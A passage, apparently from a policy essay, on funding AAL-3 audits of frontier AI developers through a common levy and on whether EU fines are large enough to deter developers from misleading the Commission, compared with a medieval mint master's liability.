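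The largest developers could easily afford an AAL-3 audit. If one cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.05 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic is estimated to have spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, could cover the cost without letting any developer choose its own auditor.

Penalties also have to be large enough to deter lying. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of €40 billion, so the largest European fine would be €1.2 billion. A 10 per cent chance of receiving that fine for misleading the Commission about a model would have an expected cost of €120 million. A lie that brought in €200 million of extra profit would still be worth telling, unless the developer also feared for its reputation or thought the Commission might take the model off the market. The mint master, by contrast, owed the king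 any shortfall in full, so he gained nothing from poor coins as long as the officials collected the debt.
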